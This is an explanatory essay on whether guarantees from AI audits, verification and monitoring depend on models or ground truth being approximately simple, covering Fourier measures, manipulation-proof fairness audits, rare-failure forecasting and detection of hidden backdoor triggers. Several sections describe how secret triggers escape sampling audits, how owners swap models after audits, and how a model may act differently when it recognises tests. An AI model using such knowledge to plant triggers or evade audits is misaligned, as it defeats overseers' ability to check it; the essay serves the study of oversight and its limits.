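# Do guarantees about AI oversight depend on models being approximately simple?

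## What a simplicity assumption is

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and whether people can safely rely on it. Auditors test a system before release, verifiers try to prove facts about it, and monitors watch it in use. Some of their methods come with a guarantee that the method succeeds with a stated probability, using a stated amount of resources, provided its assumptions hold. Often one of those assumptions is that some object is simple, or nearly so. The object may be the system, the correct answers to the questions people ask it, an argument for one of those answers, or the stream of inputs. A simplicity assumption requires the object to lie in or near a low-complexity class, meaning a set of functions that is small or easy by a stated measure.

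Most of the systems at issue are language models, which are programs that take a text and output a score for each possible next word or word fragment. The program computes these scores by combining the text with the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, in a fixed pattern of arithmetic. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them so that the outputs better fit a huge collection of examples. An engineer can see every weight of a finished model and still not know on which inputs it will misbehave.

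Testing alone cannot close that gap. Bun (2022), in *BLR Test, Influence*, imagines a friend handing over a function as a sealed box. To be certain that it computes what the friend claims, one has to try every input, because it could be wrong on exactly one. For inputs of 20 bits that means 1,048,576 trials, and for 300 bits the number of trials has 91 digits. Reading the program is not a general solution either. A position paper, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), cites the classical result that no procedure can decide non-trivial properties of all programs in a sufficiently expressive language. These are worst-case results, so a procedure may still work on a restricted set of systems, and a simplicity assumption specifies that set.

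### A guarantee taken apart

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a program f correctly computes the parity of some fixed set of its input bits on all but a fraction ε of inputs. O'Donnell (2021), in a textbook on Boolean functions, proves that one can recover the right answer at any input x by running f twice. The first run is on a random string y, and the second is on x+y, which is x with its bits flipped wherever y has a 1. If both answers are right, their sum, counting 1+1 as 0, is the right answer for x. Each of the two strings, taken by itself, is uniformly random, so each answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

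The assumption in this guarantee is that f is within ε of a parity. The conclusion is that the procedure, which runs f twice, gives a correct answer with probability at least 1−2ε for every x, including the inputs on which f is wrong. With ε at 1%, repeating the procedure five times with fresh random strings and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of error to below one in ten thousand. Without the assumption, the procedure still runs f twice and returns one bit, but the guarantee no longer holds. If f is a table of coin tosses, that bit is no better than a coin toss for almost every x.

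### The measures

Different guarantees rely on different measures of simplicity. One is the VC dimension of a class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The number of examples needed to learn a member of the class grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the example of all functions that are 1 at a single input and 0 elsewhere. Any one input can get either label, but no function in the class labels two inputs 1, so the VC dimension is 1, even though the class has 2ⁿ members on n-bit inputs.

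Three more measures come from Fourier analysis on bit strings. If we write the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1, in both inputs and outputs, then a parity is a product of bits. Every function can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of parities, and the weights are called its Fourier coefficients. For example, the majority vote of three bits is ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. Each coefficient equals the share of inputs on which the function agrees with that parity minus the share on which it disagrees, and the squares of the coefficients add up to 1.

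The Fourier degree is the number of bits in the longest product with a non-zero coefficient, which is 3 for the majority vote. The sparsity is the number of non-zero coefficients, here 4. A function is Fourier-heavy if none of its non-zero coefficients is small; for the majority vote they all have size ½. Heaviness limits sparsity, because at most 1/τ² coefficients can have size τ or more when their squares add up to 1. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) count shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits as Fourier-heavy. A decision tree tests one bit at a time, using each result to choose the next bit, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. Its depth is the largest number of tests on any path.

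The rank of a table of numbers is the smallest number of its rows that can be scaled and added together to produce all the others. A multiplication table has rank 1 because every row is a multiple of the first. The logit rank of a language model is the rank of its table of output scores, which has a row for each beginning of a text and a column for each continuation.

Circuit depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. With gates that take two bits each, computing the parity of eight bits needs depth 3, with four gates in the first step, two in the second and one in the third. A related quantity for language models is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through readable text, such as the chain of thought it writes while working towards an answer.

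The description length of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. One line of code can produce a million zeros, but a program that produces a record of a million coin tosses almost always needs about a million bits.

### The measures disagree

Two functions on 20-bit inputs show how much these measures can differ. One is the parity of all 20 bits. The other is 1 at a single input and 0 at all others.

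| | Parity of 20 bits | A single exception |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier degree | 20 | 20 |
| Non-zero Fourier coefficients | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| Smallest non-zero coefficient | 1 | about 0.000002 |
| Leaves of the smallest decision tree | 1,048,576 | 21 |
| Circuit depth, two-input gates | 5 | 5 |
| VC dimension of all functions of the kind | 20 | 1 |
| Chance that flipping a given bit changes the output | 1 | about 0.000002 |
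| Description | one line | one line and a 20-bit address |

Parity is as sparse and as heavy as a function can be, and it has a short description. But it also has the highest possible degree, and flipping any input bit changes its output. The function with one exception has the worst possible sparsity, but it belongs to a class of VC dimension 1.

Whether a method works depends on which measure of simplicity is used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) presents a learning theorem that assumes low degree. Suppose inputs are uniformly random and the squared coefficients from degree k upwards add up to at most ε. An algorithm can then estimate all coefficients below degree k from labelled examples, add up the corresponding products, and predict the sign of the sum. With enough examples, it is wrong on at most a 2ε fraction of inputs. The work required depends on the number of coefficients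 to estimate. For 100-bit inputs, there are 5,051 of degree 2 or less and about 19 trillion of degree 10 or less.

Given examples of the parity of all 100 bits, this algorithm estimates every coefficient as roughly zero and predicts no better than guessing. But parity is easy to learn another way. Each labelled example is a linear equation about which bits belong to the set, and as Zhao notes, Gaussian elimination solves the system in polynomial time if the labels contain no errors. Slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough. Evidence that trained networks have short descriptions would therefore not support a guarantee that needs low degree. Some kinds of simplicity do imply others. The coefficients of a degree-k function with outputs ±1 are all multiples of 2^(1−k), so low degree implies heaviness. The converse is false, since parity is heavy but has degree 100.

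### What "approximately" leaves out

A function can lose exact simplicity when a single output changes. For example, changing one output of the 20-bit parity function raises the number of non-zero coefficients from 1 to 1,048,576. O'Donnell sets the proof as an exercise. Up to scaling, each coefficient is a sum of +1s and −1s, with one term for every input where the function is 1. The change makes the number of terms odd, so the sum cannot be zero. A trained network is unlikely to match a parity, or any other simple function, on every input, so useful assumptions require only approximate simplicity. This means that the function differs from some member of the low-complexity class by at most a small amount, measured on a stated distribution of inputs.

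For functions with two possible outputs, that amount is usually the probability that the two functions disagree on a random input. The function with a single exception disagrees with the constant 0 on one input in 1,048,576, so by this standard it is almost exactly constant, even though every one of its Fourier coefficients is non-zero. The squares of all its coefficients except the constant term add up to only about four millionths of the total. The uncertainty principle that appears in *Counting Small Induced Subgraphs* (2024) explains why a single exception affects every coefficient. For any function on n-bit inputs that is not 0 everywhere, the number of inputs at which it is non-zero times the number of its non-zero coefficients is at least 2ⁿ. Behaviour confined to a few inputs must therefore be spread over many coefficients. For example, a function with outputs 0 and 1 that is 1 at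 just ten of the 1,048,576 inputs has at least 104,858 non-zero coefficients.

Suppose that the output 1 means "approve the payment" and that the exceptional input is a string known only to a thief. Ten thousand random tests have less than a 1% chance of hitting it. An input on which a model departs from the behaviour it shows almost everywhere else is called a trigger. Closeness on average puts no limit on what the model does there. Worst-case closeness, which requires the two functions to be close at every input, would rule the trigger out. But this assumes that the trigger an auditor is looking for doesn't exist, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it is a far stronger promise than average accuracy.

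Average closeness also depends on who supplies the inputs. If the thief sends half of the traffic, the distance from the constant 0 rises from one in a million to one half.

Self-correction can extend a parity program's correctness from most inputs to every input only because the parity of x can be computed from the parities of other, random inputs. The constant function has the same property, so the same two runs of the payment program would almost certainly give 0 for the thief's string. This helps if 0 is the right answer, but whether it is depends on the facts about payments, not on any property of the program.

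### Which object is simple

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that buys a model from a company it cannot fully trust and uses it to flag fraudulent filings. Four different things in this example might be simple.

A simplicity assumption can be about the model or about the ground truth, for example which filings really are fraudulent. Christiano and colleagues make theirs about the model, requiring both the original function and the tampered version to come from a known class, such as small decision trees. Goldwasser and colleagues make theirs about the ground truth. They assume nothing about the model that they cannot check directly, since an attacker may have built it.

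A simplicity assumption can also be about the argument that a filing is fraudulent, which a human official has to judge. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a debate method whose proof requires arguments to be stable and to rest on independent pieces of evidence. An explanation of how the model works falls into the same category. Finally, the assumption can be about the distribution of filings, including the rare ones that cause a failure. The same agenda calls for ways to estimate the probability of these failures, and any estimate that extrapolates from common cases has to assume that the rare ones follow some regular pattern.

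Assuming that one of these is simple does not imply that the others are. A model can be complicated even when the ground truth is simple, since it may follow a simple rule everywhere except at a trigger. The reverse is also possible. A program that passes every filing computes a constant, and if one filing in fifty is fraudulent, it is right 98% of the time but catches no fraud. The simplicity of an argument is independent of both, and a short argument can be wrong. A network might also output 0 on every input because millions of its weights happen to cancel. Its function would be about as simple as a function can be, but the explanation of why it never outputs 1 could be enormous.

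The distribution of inputs can also change what counts as simple. Zhao stresses that a function's Fourier structure is relative to that distribution. In the 20-bit parity example, if every bit except the first is 1 only once in a thousand inputs, the parity differs from a copy of the first bit on less than 2% of inputs, so a function of degree 20 is approximately a function of degree 1. If the inputs later become uniform, the two functions disagree half of the time, even though the model is unchanged.

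### Silent failure

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed that machine-learning systems given unexpected inputs "tend to fail silently" instead of producing a warning. The methods that check these systems can also fail silently. A method fails silently when its assumption is false but its output looks the same as it would if the assumption were true.

Self-correction can fail when the ground truth has an exception the auditor doesn't know about. Suppose the auditor believes the ground truth is a parity on 20 bits, but at one input the right answer is the opposite of the parity's value. The model has learned this exception and is correct everywhere. At the exceptional input, self-correction returns the parity's value, which is wrong. Repeating the procedure is very unlikely to reveal the error, because a run gives a different result only when the random string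 is one of two particular strings out of 1,048,576. The auditor would see nearly all the runs agree and mistake the model's correct answer for a planted fault.

Some assumptions take few queries to check. One can test whether a function f is close to a parity by picking random x and y and checking whether f(x)+f(y) equals f(x+y). O'Donnell proves that if f passes this three-query test with probability 1−ε, it is within ε of a parity. The test establishes closeness only on average, so the model in the auditor's case would have passed it almost every time.

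Assumptions about inputs can be much harder to check. In *Testable Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto Jr. and colleagues (2026) consider testers for monotone functions, whose output never drops from 1 to 0 when an input bit rises from 0 to 1. If the inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits, about √n queries are enough. But confirming from samples that the inputs are uniform takes a number of samples exponential in n, so the tester loses its speed advantage.

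Their remedy is to let a tester answer "Abstain". It may abstain only when its assumption about the inputs fails, and even then any verdict it gives must be right, with high probability. The idea extends Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022), which defined a tester for a learner's assumption about its inputs. For some classes, the added safety requires few extra queries. Chen and colleagues can test whether a function is an AND of some of its bits, or their negations, with a number of queries that does not grow with n. They prove that for monotone functions, even a tester that can abstain needs a number of queries exponential in roughly the fourth root of n.

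## Theorems on audits by sampling and queries

The most basic audit runs a model on random inputs and counts the outcomes, and its guarantee does not require the model to be simple. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of loan applications a model refuses. If the auditor draws n applications independently from the population, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the sample share differs from the true share by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Estimating the share to within 0.01 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 18,400 applications. This number is the same for a shallow decision tree and a network with a trillion weights, because the proof uses only the independence of the draws and the fact that each answer is 0 or 1. By the same inequality, estimating the difference between two groups' refusal rates to within 0.01 with the same confidence takes about 36,900 applications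 from each group.

The guarantee still requires the model to stay the same after the audit and the test inputs to come from the population that the conclusion is about. The second condition fails if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

Sampling requires many trials when failures are rare. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent trials show no failures is (1−p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 18,400 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly one in 6,100, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use receive billions a day. A model that passes 1,000 test queries without a failure could still fail on three million queries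 per billion.

### Extrapolating the tail

Jones and colleagues try to learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each query was to cause a failure. A language model usually picks its words at random, weighted by its scores, so the same query may produce 999 refusals and then dangerous instructions. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It can be positive and measurable even if every answer in the test was a refusal.

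The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. It takes the ten highest scores in the test, fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high, and extends the line to fractions too small for the test to reach. Along this line, −log p shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of queries have probabilities of at least 10⁻¹² and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has halved, so the forecast threshold is 10⁻³ for the top 0.01% and about 3% for the top 0.001%. From a test of 1,000 queries whose worst case was around one in a million, the method would therefore predict that the worst of 100,000 queries succeeds about once in 30 attempts.

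The simplicity assumption here concerns the tail of the distribution of queries. In extreme value theory, the largest of many independent draws tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three families of distributions, and the straight line belongs to one of these, the Gumbel family. The argument for choosing the line is an analogy with training. The training loss of language models falls regularly with more optimisation, and drawing more queries and keeping the worst is a crude kind of optimisation. This analogy makes the line reasonable to try, but it doesn't prove that the tail is straight.

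The method worked moderately well in experiments. The team generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and ran them on two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base versions. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

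Suppose that one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time. A test of 1,000 queries misses the phrase with 98% probability. Its ten highest scores then come from ordinary queries, and the line fits them as well as it would for a model without the weakness, so the fit gives no warning. The forecast for 100,000 queries might be one in a million, but the phrase would turn up about twice and work both times. Jones and colleagues suggest checking how well the extreme-value distribution fits, but that check covers only the part of the tail that the sample reached. They also acknowledge that they extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and kept the source of queries fixed, whereas real attackers adapt. Other researchers try to estimate the probability of rare outputs from a network's weights, which avoids waiting for a bad sample.

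### When the owner can change the model

A lender could show an auditor a fair model and then deploy a more profitable one. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study audits whose results remain accurate after such a switch. The auditor knows which class of models the lender uses, such as linear classifiers, and wants to estimate demographic parity, the difference between two groups' approval rates. After the audit, the lender may switch to any model in the class that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries, since repeating the queries would expose a model that didn't. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if every model in the class that agrees with the recorded answers has a parity within ε of the reported figure.

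An auditor who knows the class of rules the lender may use can need very few queries. Suppose applicants have 1,023 distinct incomes and the lender approves everyone above some cutoff. There are 1,024 possible rules, and ten queries, each halving the range, identify the one in use. The lender then cannot switch to another rule in the class without contradicting one of its answers. If the lender may use any rule at all, ten answers leave its decisions on the other 1,013 incomes open. Choosing the queries at random does not stop the lender from changing the decisions that were not queried. Yan and Zhang describe a group in which a random half of the members is enough to estimate the approval rate accurately, but the lender can afterwards move the rate by up to one half by changing its decisions for the other members.

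Their practical algorithm fits a model to the answers so far, then searches the class for two models that match the fitted one on the chosen queries but differ as much as possible in parity. If their parities differ by more than 2ε, it adds inputs on which the two models disagree and repeats the search. When no such pair remains, it queries the lender's model on the chosen inputs. If the answers match the fitted model, the audit ends. Otherwise, the algorithm fits a new one. The algorithm must repeatedly find the best-fitting member of the class under constraints, which is realistic for small models but takes a great deal of computation for large ones. The best possible deterministic strategy would use fewer queries, but Yan and Zhang prove that even approximating how many it needs is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

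The size of the class limits the savings, even if the model never changes. For linear classifiers on d features, with normally distributed features in each group, the number of queries needed is about the smaller of d and 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000, so knowing that the model is linear helps a lot with 50 features and hardly at all with 50,000. A similar lower bound holds for every class of VC dimension 1,600 or more, for some distribution of inputs.

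*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the extreme case in which the class contains every possible function. The range of parities still open to the owner is then exactly 2 minus the sum of the fractions of each group that the auditor has queried. Parity runs from −1 to 1, so a range of 2 means that the audit has ruled out nothing. The owner reaches one end of the range by approving every unqueried member of one group and refusing every unqueried member of the other, and reaches the other end by doing the reverse. If the auditor queries 10% of each group, the range is still 1.8.

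Only the number of members the auditor queries from each group matters, not which members they are or whether earlier answers guide the choice. Random selection within each group is therefore as good as any other strategy. With 300 applicants in one group and 700 in the other, using 100 queries on the smaller group leaves a range of 1.67, and spreading them in proportion to group size leaves 1.8. The theorem also covers an auditor who does not know what class the owner uses, because that auditor has to allow for every function.

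No real model class contains every function, so Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to models that can fit arbitrary labels on a limited set of inputs and still predict well elsewhere, as large networks often do. They conclude that large models in production cannot be audited more efficiently than by random sampling. The extension is weaker than the theorem because it gives only a lower bound on the remaining room for manipulation, which does not show that all audits of the same size do equally well.

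The experiments used three tables of personal data, with 395 to 22,268 rows, and 500 settings of linear models, small neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees. They measured a class's capacity by how well it could fit random labels, then audited a random 10% of each table. Manipulability rose with capacity. On the income and student data, the most flexible tree models left a range of almost 2. Linear models were easy to audit on the two larger tables but not on the smallest, where even they could fit most labellings. On COMPAS, a set of records on criminal reoffending, no class had much capacity and the effect was weaker.

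The set of models the owner could switch to has to be simple here. Evidence that a trained network computes something simple would not help this auditor unless the owner were also required to replace it only with simple models. How far owners would actually go is a separate question. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves lower bounds on manipulation for any limited number of queries, with diminishing returns from additional queries, but the changes in its experiments were much smaller than the worst case.

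Some methods do not need the class. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker of a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that the model answering customers is the one that passed the audit. This prevents the owner from switching models after the audit, however complex the model is. According to a survey of such methods in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the owner has to cooperate in running the protocol, and the computation may be heavy. The same survey describes auditors who use prior knowledge of the ground truth to detect manipulation, which works only as long as the owner does not know exactly what the auditors know.

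### A dimension fitted to the property

An audit that tightly constrains a model also blocks legitimate updates. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) therefore lets the owner announce a new class of models in advance, such as neural networks to replace linear models. The auditor sees labelled samples from the current model, whose class may be unknown, and has to find a model in the new class with the same gap between groups. In a stronger version of the task, the auditor has to find all such models.

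They replace VC dimension with the SP dimension, named after statistical parity, another term for demographic parity. It counts labellings as different only if they produce different gaps between the groups' approval rates. Take three applicants, two from one group and one from the other, whom a linear classifier in the plane can label in all eight ways. These labellings produce only five distinct gaps, partly because approving either one of the two applicants in the larger group has the same effect. The dimension therefore falls from log₂ 8 = 3 to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3. The basic task needs a number of samples at least proportional to the SP dimension divided by ε², and an algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of that when neither group is too small.

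This probably saves little for large classes. By the paper's formula, 20 applicants split evenly between the groups have 2²⁰ + 20 − 2¹⁰ − 2¹⁰ labellings that count as different, which gives a dimension of 19.997 instead of 20. Ajarra and Basu say that auditing requires as many samples as learning, up to constant factors. They also prove that no class of infinite VC dimension can be audited in their sense. This is consistent with the guarantee for random sampling, which estimates the gap for one fixed model of any complexity. The dimension matters in their setting because the auditor has to judge every candidate replacement from the same sample, and a rich enough class always contains some model that looks fair on the sample but isn't. In their experiments, 1,000 samples gave errors of 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on student data, but they had replaced each infinite class with a finite number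 of models drawn from it.

### The Active Fourier Auditor

Another approach assumes nothing about the owner's class and looks for structure in the model itself. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) uses the fact that some properties depend on a function only through its Fourier coefficients. One is robustness, the chance that the output changes when noise flips some input bits. If the inputs are uniformly random and noise flips each bit with probability 10%, this chance is (1 − S)/2, where S is the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by 0.8 once for every bit in its parity. The majority vote of three bits has three one-bit coefficients and one three-bit coefficient, all of size ½, so S = ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.512 = 0.728 and the output changes 13.6% of the time.

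A function on 20 bits has 1,048,576 coefficients, too many to estimate one by one. The auditor finds the large ones with a search that Goldreich and Levin published in 1989:

1. Put all the parities in one bucket, whose total squared weight is 1.
2. Split the bucket into the parities that include the first bit and those that don't.
3. Estimate the total squared weight in each half. To do this, query the model on pairs of inputs that share all the bits not yet used for splitting and have independent random values in the others. Multiply the two outputs together, adjust the sign for the parity of the bits already assigned to the bucket, and average over many pairs.
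4. Discard any bucket whose weight is below a threshold, and split the rest on the next bit.
5. Stop when each surviving bucket holds a single parity, then put the surviving coefficients into the formula for the property.

To find coefficients of size 0.1 or more, the algorithm keeps only buckets with a weight of at least 0.01, so it keeps at most 100 buckets in any round. For 20 bits, it needs at most about 4,000 weight estimates. For non-uniform inputs, Ajarra and colleagues use a modified set of parities suited to the distribution.

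The search works only if the model is approximately Fourier-heavy, with little of its weight in coefficients below the threshold. For example, the largest coefficients of the majority vote of 1,001 bits have size about 0.025, so a search for coefficients of 0.1 or more finds none. The formula then gives a 50% chance that noise changes the output, when the true figure is about 20%. The auditor can detect this failure by adding up the squares of the coefficients found, which fall far short of 1. The same check would miss a single exceptional input among a million, because such an input shifts only a few millionths of the total weight.

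The method has a smaller theoretical advantage when measuring the gap between groups. With uniform inputs, that gap is the size of the coefficient on the group-membership bit, which can be estimated from random samples. The paper's bound for group fairness grows as 1/ε², the same rate as plain sampling, while its bound for robustness grows as 1/ε.

The measured errors in estimating the gap were nevertheless smaller than those of random sampling in all nine combinations of data and model:

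| Data | Model | Random sampling | Active Fourier Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 0.077 | 0.006 |
| COMPAS | Small neural network | 0.225 | 0.147 |
| COMPAS | Random forest | 0.077 | 0.006 |
| Student results | Logistic regression | 0.132 | 0.030 |
| Student results | Small neural network | 0.225 | 0.147 |
| Student results | Random forest | 0.077 | 0.006 |
| Drug use | Logistic regression | 0.254 | 0.220 |
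| Drug use | Small neural network | 0.116 | 0.040 |
| Drug use | Random forest | 0.127 | 0.120 |

Yan and Zhang's algorithm and its variants could not scale to most of these cases. According to the paper's text, they ran only for logistic regression on COMPAS, where the auditor had the finite list of candidate models the algorithms require, but the published table has a dash for that case too.

These results deserve some caution. The errors for the neural network and the random forest are identical on COMPAS and on the student data, which looks more like a copying mistake than a coincidence. The baseline's error of 0.225 is also surprisingly large, since fifty independent draws from each group would normally estimate the gap with an average error of 0.08 or less. This suggests very small samples or draws from the wrong population. The paper describes the baseline as sampling from the space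 of input features, but it computed the true gap on the dataset. There is also no clear pattern by model type, since the neural network was the hardest case on two datasets but showed the largest improvement on the third.

### Checking a model that someone else trained

The methods described so far measure a property of a model. A client who has paid a company to train a model may instead want to know whether it is about as accurate as it could have been. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) study when checking this takes less data than training in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. A cryptographic proof that the company ran the promised training program would not answer the client's question, because the company may have run the program correctly on poor data.

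The question is easy if some function in a known class fits the ground truth almost perfectly. The client then estimates the model's error on fresh labelled examples and accepts the model if the estimate is below ε. This takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, while learning takes at least on the order of d/ε, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Ignoring constants, checking at ε = 1% takes fewer examples than learning once d exceeds 100, and the advantage grows without limit as d does. The simplicity assumption applies only to the ground truth, so the model can be any function.

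Without that assumption, an error of 15% is hard to interpret, because it may be the best that any function in the class can do or it may be very poor. The client needs evidence that nothing in the class does much better, and the company can sometimes supply evidence that is easy to check. Suppose the class consists of rules that predict repayment above some income cutoff. The company states that 10% of all applicants earn less than $40,000 and repaid, while another 10% earn more and defaulted. Any cutoff at or above $40,000 gets the first 10% wrong, and any lower cutoff gets the second 10% wrong. So every rule in the class has an error of at least 10%, and a proposed rule with an error of 11% is within one percentage point of the best. The client only has to confirm the two percentages by sampling and does not have to trust the company.

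Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to a class with many cutoffs, for which the client needs significantly fewer examples than a learner does. For functions with few non-zero Fourier coefficients, they give a protocol with several rounds. The company must query the function at inputs of its choice, as in the bucket search, but the client can check the result using only random examples. They also construct a class for which checking takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. A small VC dimension therefore doesn't guarantee that checking takes far fewer examples than learning. Whether it does depends on whether the class allows short proofs that none of its members does better.

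### Testing the assumption

An auditor can use property testing to check a simplicity assumption about the model before relying on it. A property tester queries a function and has to accept it if it belongs to the class and reject it if it is far from every member. In between, either answer is allowed. The three-query test for parities is one example, and Yan and Zhang note that testing takes fewer queries than learning for decision trees, linear classifiers and several other classes. Checking an assumption can still take many examples. For the class with many cutoffs, estimating how close the ground truth is to the class without help takes roughly the square of the number of examples that a client needs with help from an untrusted company.

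Confirming the assumption that n-bit inputs are uniformly distributed takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 bits. Testable learning, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced, avoids this by testing only what the learner needs. Like the testers that can abstain, a testable learner may reject the data only if the assumption about the inputs is false, and any function it returns must have an error within ε of the best in the class. A typical testable learner checks that averages of products of a few bits match those of the uniform distribution, then fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels. For decision trees with s leaves on n bits, this takes time n^O(log(s/ε)), which is manageable for small trees.

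*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) studies tests that check whether any function in a fixed class of yes-or-no functions returns yes noticeably more or less often on the real inputs than on the assumed ones. If the class has VC dimension d, about d/ε² samples are enough to detect any difference above ε. Even for the class of all circuits of a given polynomial size, the number of samples is polynomial, though the computation may not be feasible. The paper shows that an efficient testable learner yields an efficient test of this kind, and that such a test yields a testable learner that may query the labelling function. So an auditor can check a distributional assumption with a reasonable number of samples, if the assumption only has to hold as far as simple functions can detect.

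None of these tests excludes a rare exception. Suppose a simple function on 64-bit inputs has its output changed at one secret input, chosen at random. An auditor queries the function on a billion inputs, choosing each in light of the previous answers. Unless one of them is the secret input, every answer is the same as before the change, and so is the verdict. The chance of hitting the secret input is about one in 18 billion. The argument holds whatever the auditor does with the answers, so it applies to property testers, the Active Fourier Auditor and manipulation-proof audits.

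Tests of the input distribution have the same gap. If an attacker sends one query in a million, the rate at which any function outputs yes changes by at most one in a million, far below a tolerance of 0.01. A service that handles a billion queries a day would then receive a thousand attacks a day. Lowering the tolerance ε to one in a million would raise the sample bound d/ε² to d trillion.

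## Theorems on defences against hidden triggers

An auditor who tests a model by querying it will almost never hit a secret trigger, but whoever runs the model eventually receives it, because the attacker has to send it. A defence can therefore deal with each input as it arrives. This can help even someone who can read the whole model, because under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can in theory contain triggers that no efficient inspection can find.

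### The game

Christiano and colleagues describe detection as a game over a class of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows how the detector works, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
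4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger. The defender should accept in the first case and reject in the second.

The defender gets a complete description of one function, along with one input and the value of ε, and can run the function on random inputs. The defender has no trusted labels and no copy of the other function to compare with. Guessing wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1−δ if some detector wins with probability at least 1−δ against every attacker.

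The order of the moves matters. Consider the functions that are 1 at a single input and 0 elsewhere, a class of VC dimension 1. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, it could let f be 1 at x* and f* be 1 at some other random input, so that the output at x* changes from 1 to 0. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would almost always see a function that is 1 at one random input, together with an unrelated input where the output is 0, so no detector could do noticeably better than guessing. Drawing the trigger after f is fixed rules out this strategy.

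The tradeoff is a narrower guarantee, which covers only attack strategies that work for nearly any trigger drawn from the distribution. It does not cover a thief who searches for one convenient string or uses a string that ordinary customers never send.

### Predict, repeat, vote

With unlimited computing time, the defender can try to work out what f would have output. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the function it received, then uses these examples to predict the suspicious input's label. It repeats this with fresh samples and rejects if more than half of the predictions disagree with the function's actual output. The prediction method, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994, is wrong with probability at most d/m after m−1 examples, where d is the VC dimension of the class.

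Suppose d is 100 and the attacker has changed one input in a million. The detector then uses samples of 200,000 inputs. A sample that contains a changed input may produce a bad prediction, but each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing one, and the samples are independent. With 2,000 votes, the probability that a quarter or more of the samples contain a changed input is below one in 20,000.

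A prediction can also fail because 200,000 clean examples do not determine the label at x*. More votes may not help, since the same input can be hard every time. But the trigger is random, and the average error over random inputs is at most 100/200,001, or 0.05%, so few possible triggers can be hard. A larger sample would reduce this error but be more likely to include changed inputs, so the detector uses samples of about 1/(5ε).

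Adding up the errors gives a winning probability of at least 1−15dε. Christiano and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction. For every class of VC dimension d, no detector can guarantee more than 1−(d−1)ε/2, or one half if that is larger. To enforce the limit, the attacker concentrates the distribution on d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, so the labels of the others say nothing about the label of the trigger. The best confidence is therefore 1 minus a constant times dε, with the constant somewhere between about ½ and 15. If one input in a million has changed:

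| VC dimension | The voting detector guarantees at least | No detector can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% |

Large neural networks are far below the bottom row. Published bounds on the VC dimension of networks of piecewise-linear units, a common type, grow roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers. For any architecture, the VC dimension is at most the total number of bits in the weights, because a class needs at least 2^d members to label d inputs in every way. Networks with 100 billion 16-bit weights therefore have a VC dimension of at most 1.6 trillion. With that figure, a 99% guarantee requires the attacker to change fewer than one input in 2.4 × 10¹⁵. A service with a billion queries a day would take about 6,500 years to receive that many.

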